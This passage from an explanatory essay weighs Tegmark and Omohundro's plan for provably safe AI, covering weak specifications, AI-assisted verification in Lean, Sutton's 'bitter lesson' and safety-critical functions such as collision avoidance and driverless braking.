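The theorem is usually the weak point. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list, but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof is trivial. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. No proof checker can detect the omission, because it has no information about what the person wanted beyond the specification.

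Tegmark and Omohundro would keep humans in charge of specifications, with AI helping to find gaps, but AI is already doing part of the specification work. For VeriContest, software and AI agents rewrote the original specifications in a form that could be translated into Lean. Tests confirmed 658 of the 1,007 specifications. The researchers, mostly using an AI agent, checked another 171 one by one but only 40 of the remaining 178, and found no errors. This is good evidence that the specifications are right, but it is weaker than the evidence for the proofs.

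### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a subject into their systems. This helps for a while, but general methods of search and learning overtake it as computing gets cheaper. His examples include chess, Go, computer vision and speech recognition, where statistical methods in the 1970s outperformed programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

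A fixed division into components is also a structure that people design, and foundation models have largely replaced the one-model-per-task approach, much as Sutton would have predicted. A translator needs to know some law to translate a contract and some physics to translate a textbook, so a model that learns many subjects together has an advantage over one trained for a single task.

Replacing a trained network with an ordinary program is harder, because nobody knows of one of readable size that converses like a language model. The Cyc project began writing down common-sense knowledge by hand in 1984 and accumulated millions of rules without producing such a program. If even a small language model contains a billion concepts, as Dario Amodei suspects, a program with one line for each would take about 32 years to read at a line per second. That length might be tolerable if the lines were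 independent, like the entries in a telephone directory, but a conversation can depend on almost any combination of concepts.

Tegmark and Omohundro can answer part of this objection, because Sutton's lesson concerns how a system acquires its knowledge, and in their plan a network still learns it from data. They expect the program that replaces the network to perform as well as the network did. That was true for addition, but their expectation assumes that what a network has learned can be written in a much simpler form. Nobody has shown this for language, and ARC's researchers still can't fully explain a model with 432 parameters.

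General-purpose models have meanwhile made verified software much easier to produce. EasyProver, which uses an off-the-shelf model without further training, resolved over 99 per cent of the NTP4VC benchmark, while earlier provers trained specifically for this work had managed at most 3 per cent. Developers can have an opaque model write a program and then run only the program.

### Functions that don't need a language model

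Many of the functions that could do the most damage are much narrower than conversation, such as controlling access to a computer, authorising a bank transfer or limiting the dose from an insulin pump. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. The bitter lesson hardly applies to such functions, because a more general system wouldn't perform them better.

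An aircraft with two gigabytes of memory to spare could run the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system with a lookup table instead of trained networks. Researchers replaced the original table with networks to save memory, not because the table gave bad advice.

Driverless cars are harder to divide up this way. An ordinary program can calculate when to brake for a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, and someone can prove the calculation correct. But the car still needs a trained network to recognise the pedestrian. If the network misses the pedestrian, the car won't brake for them, even though the program is working correctly.
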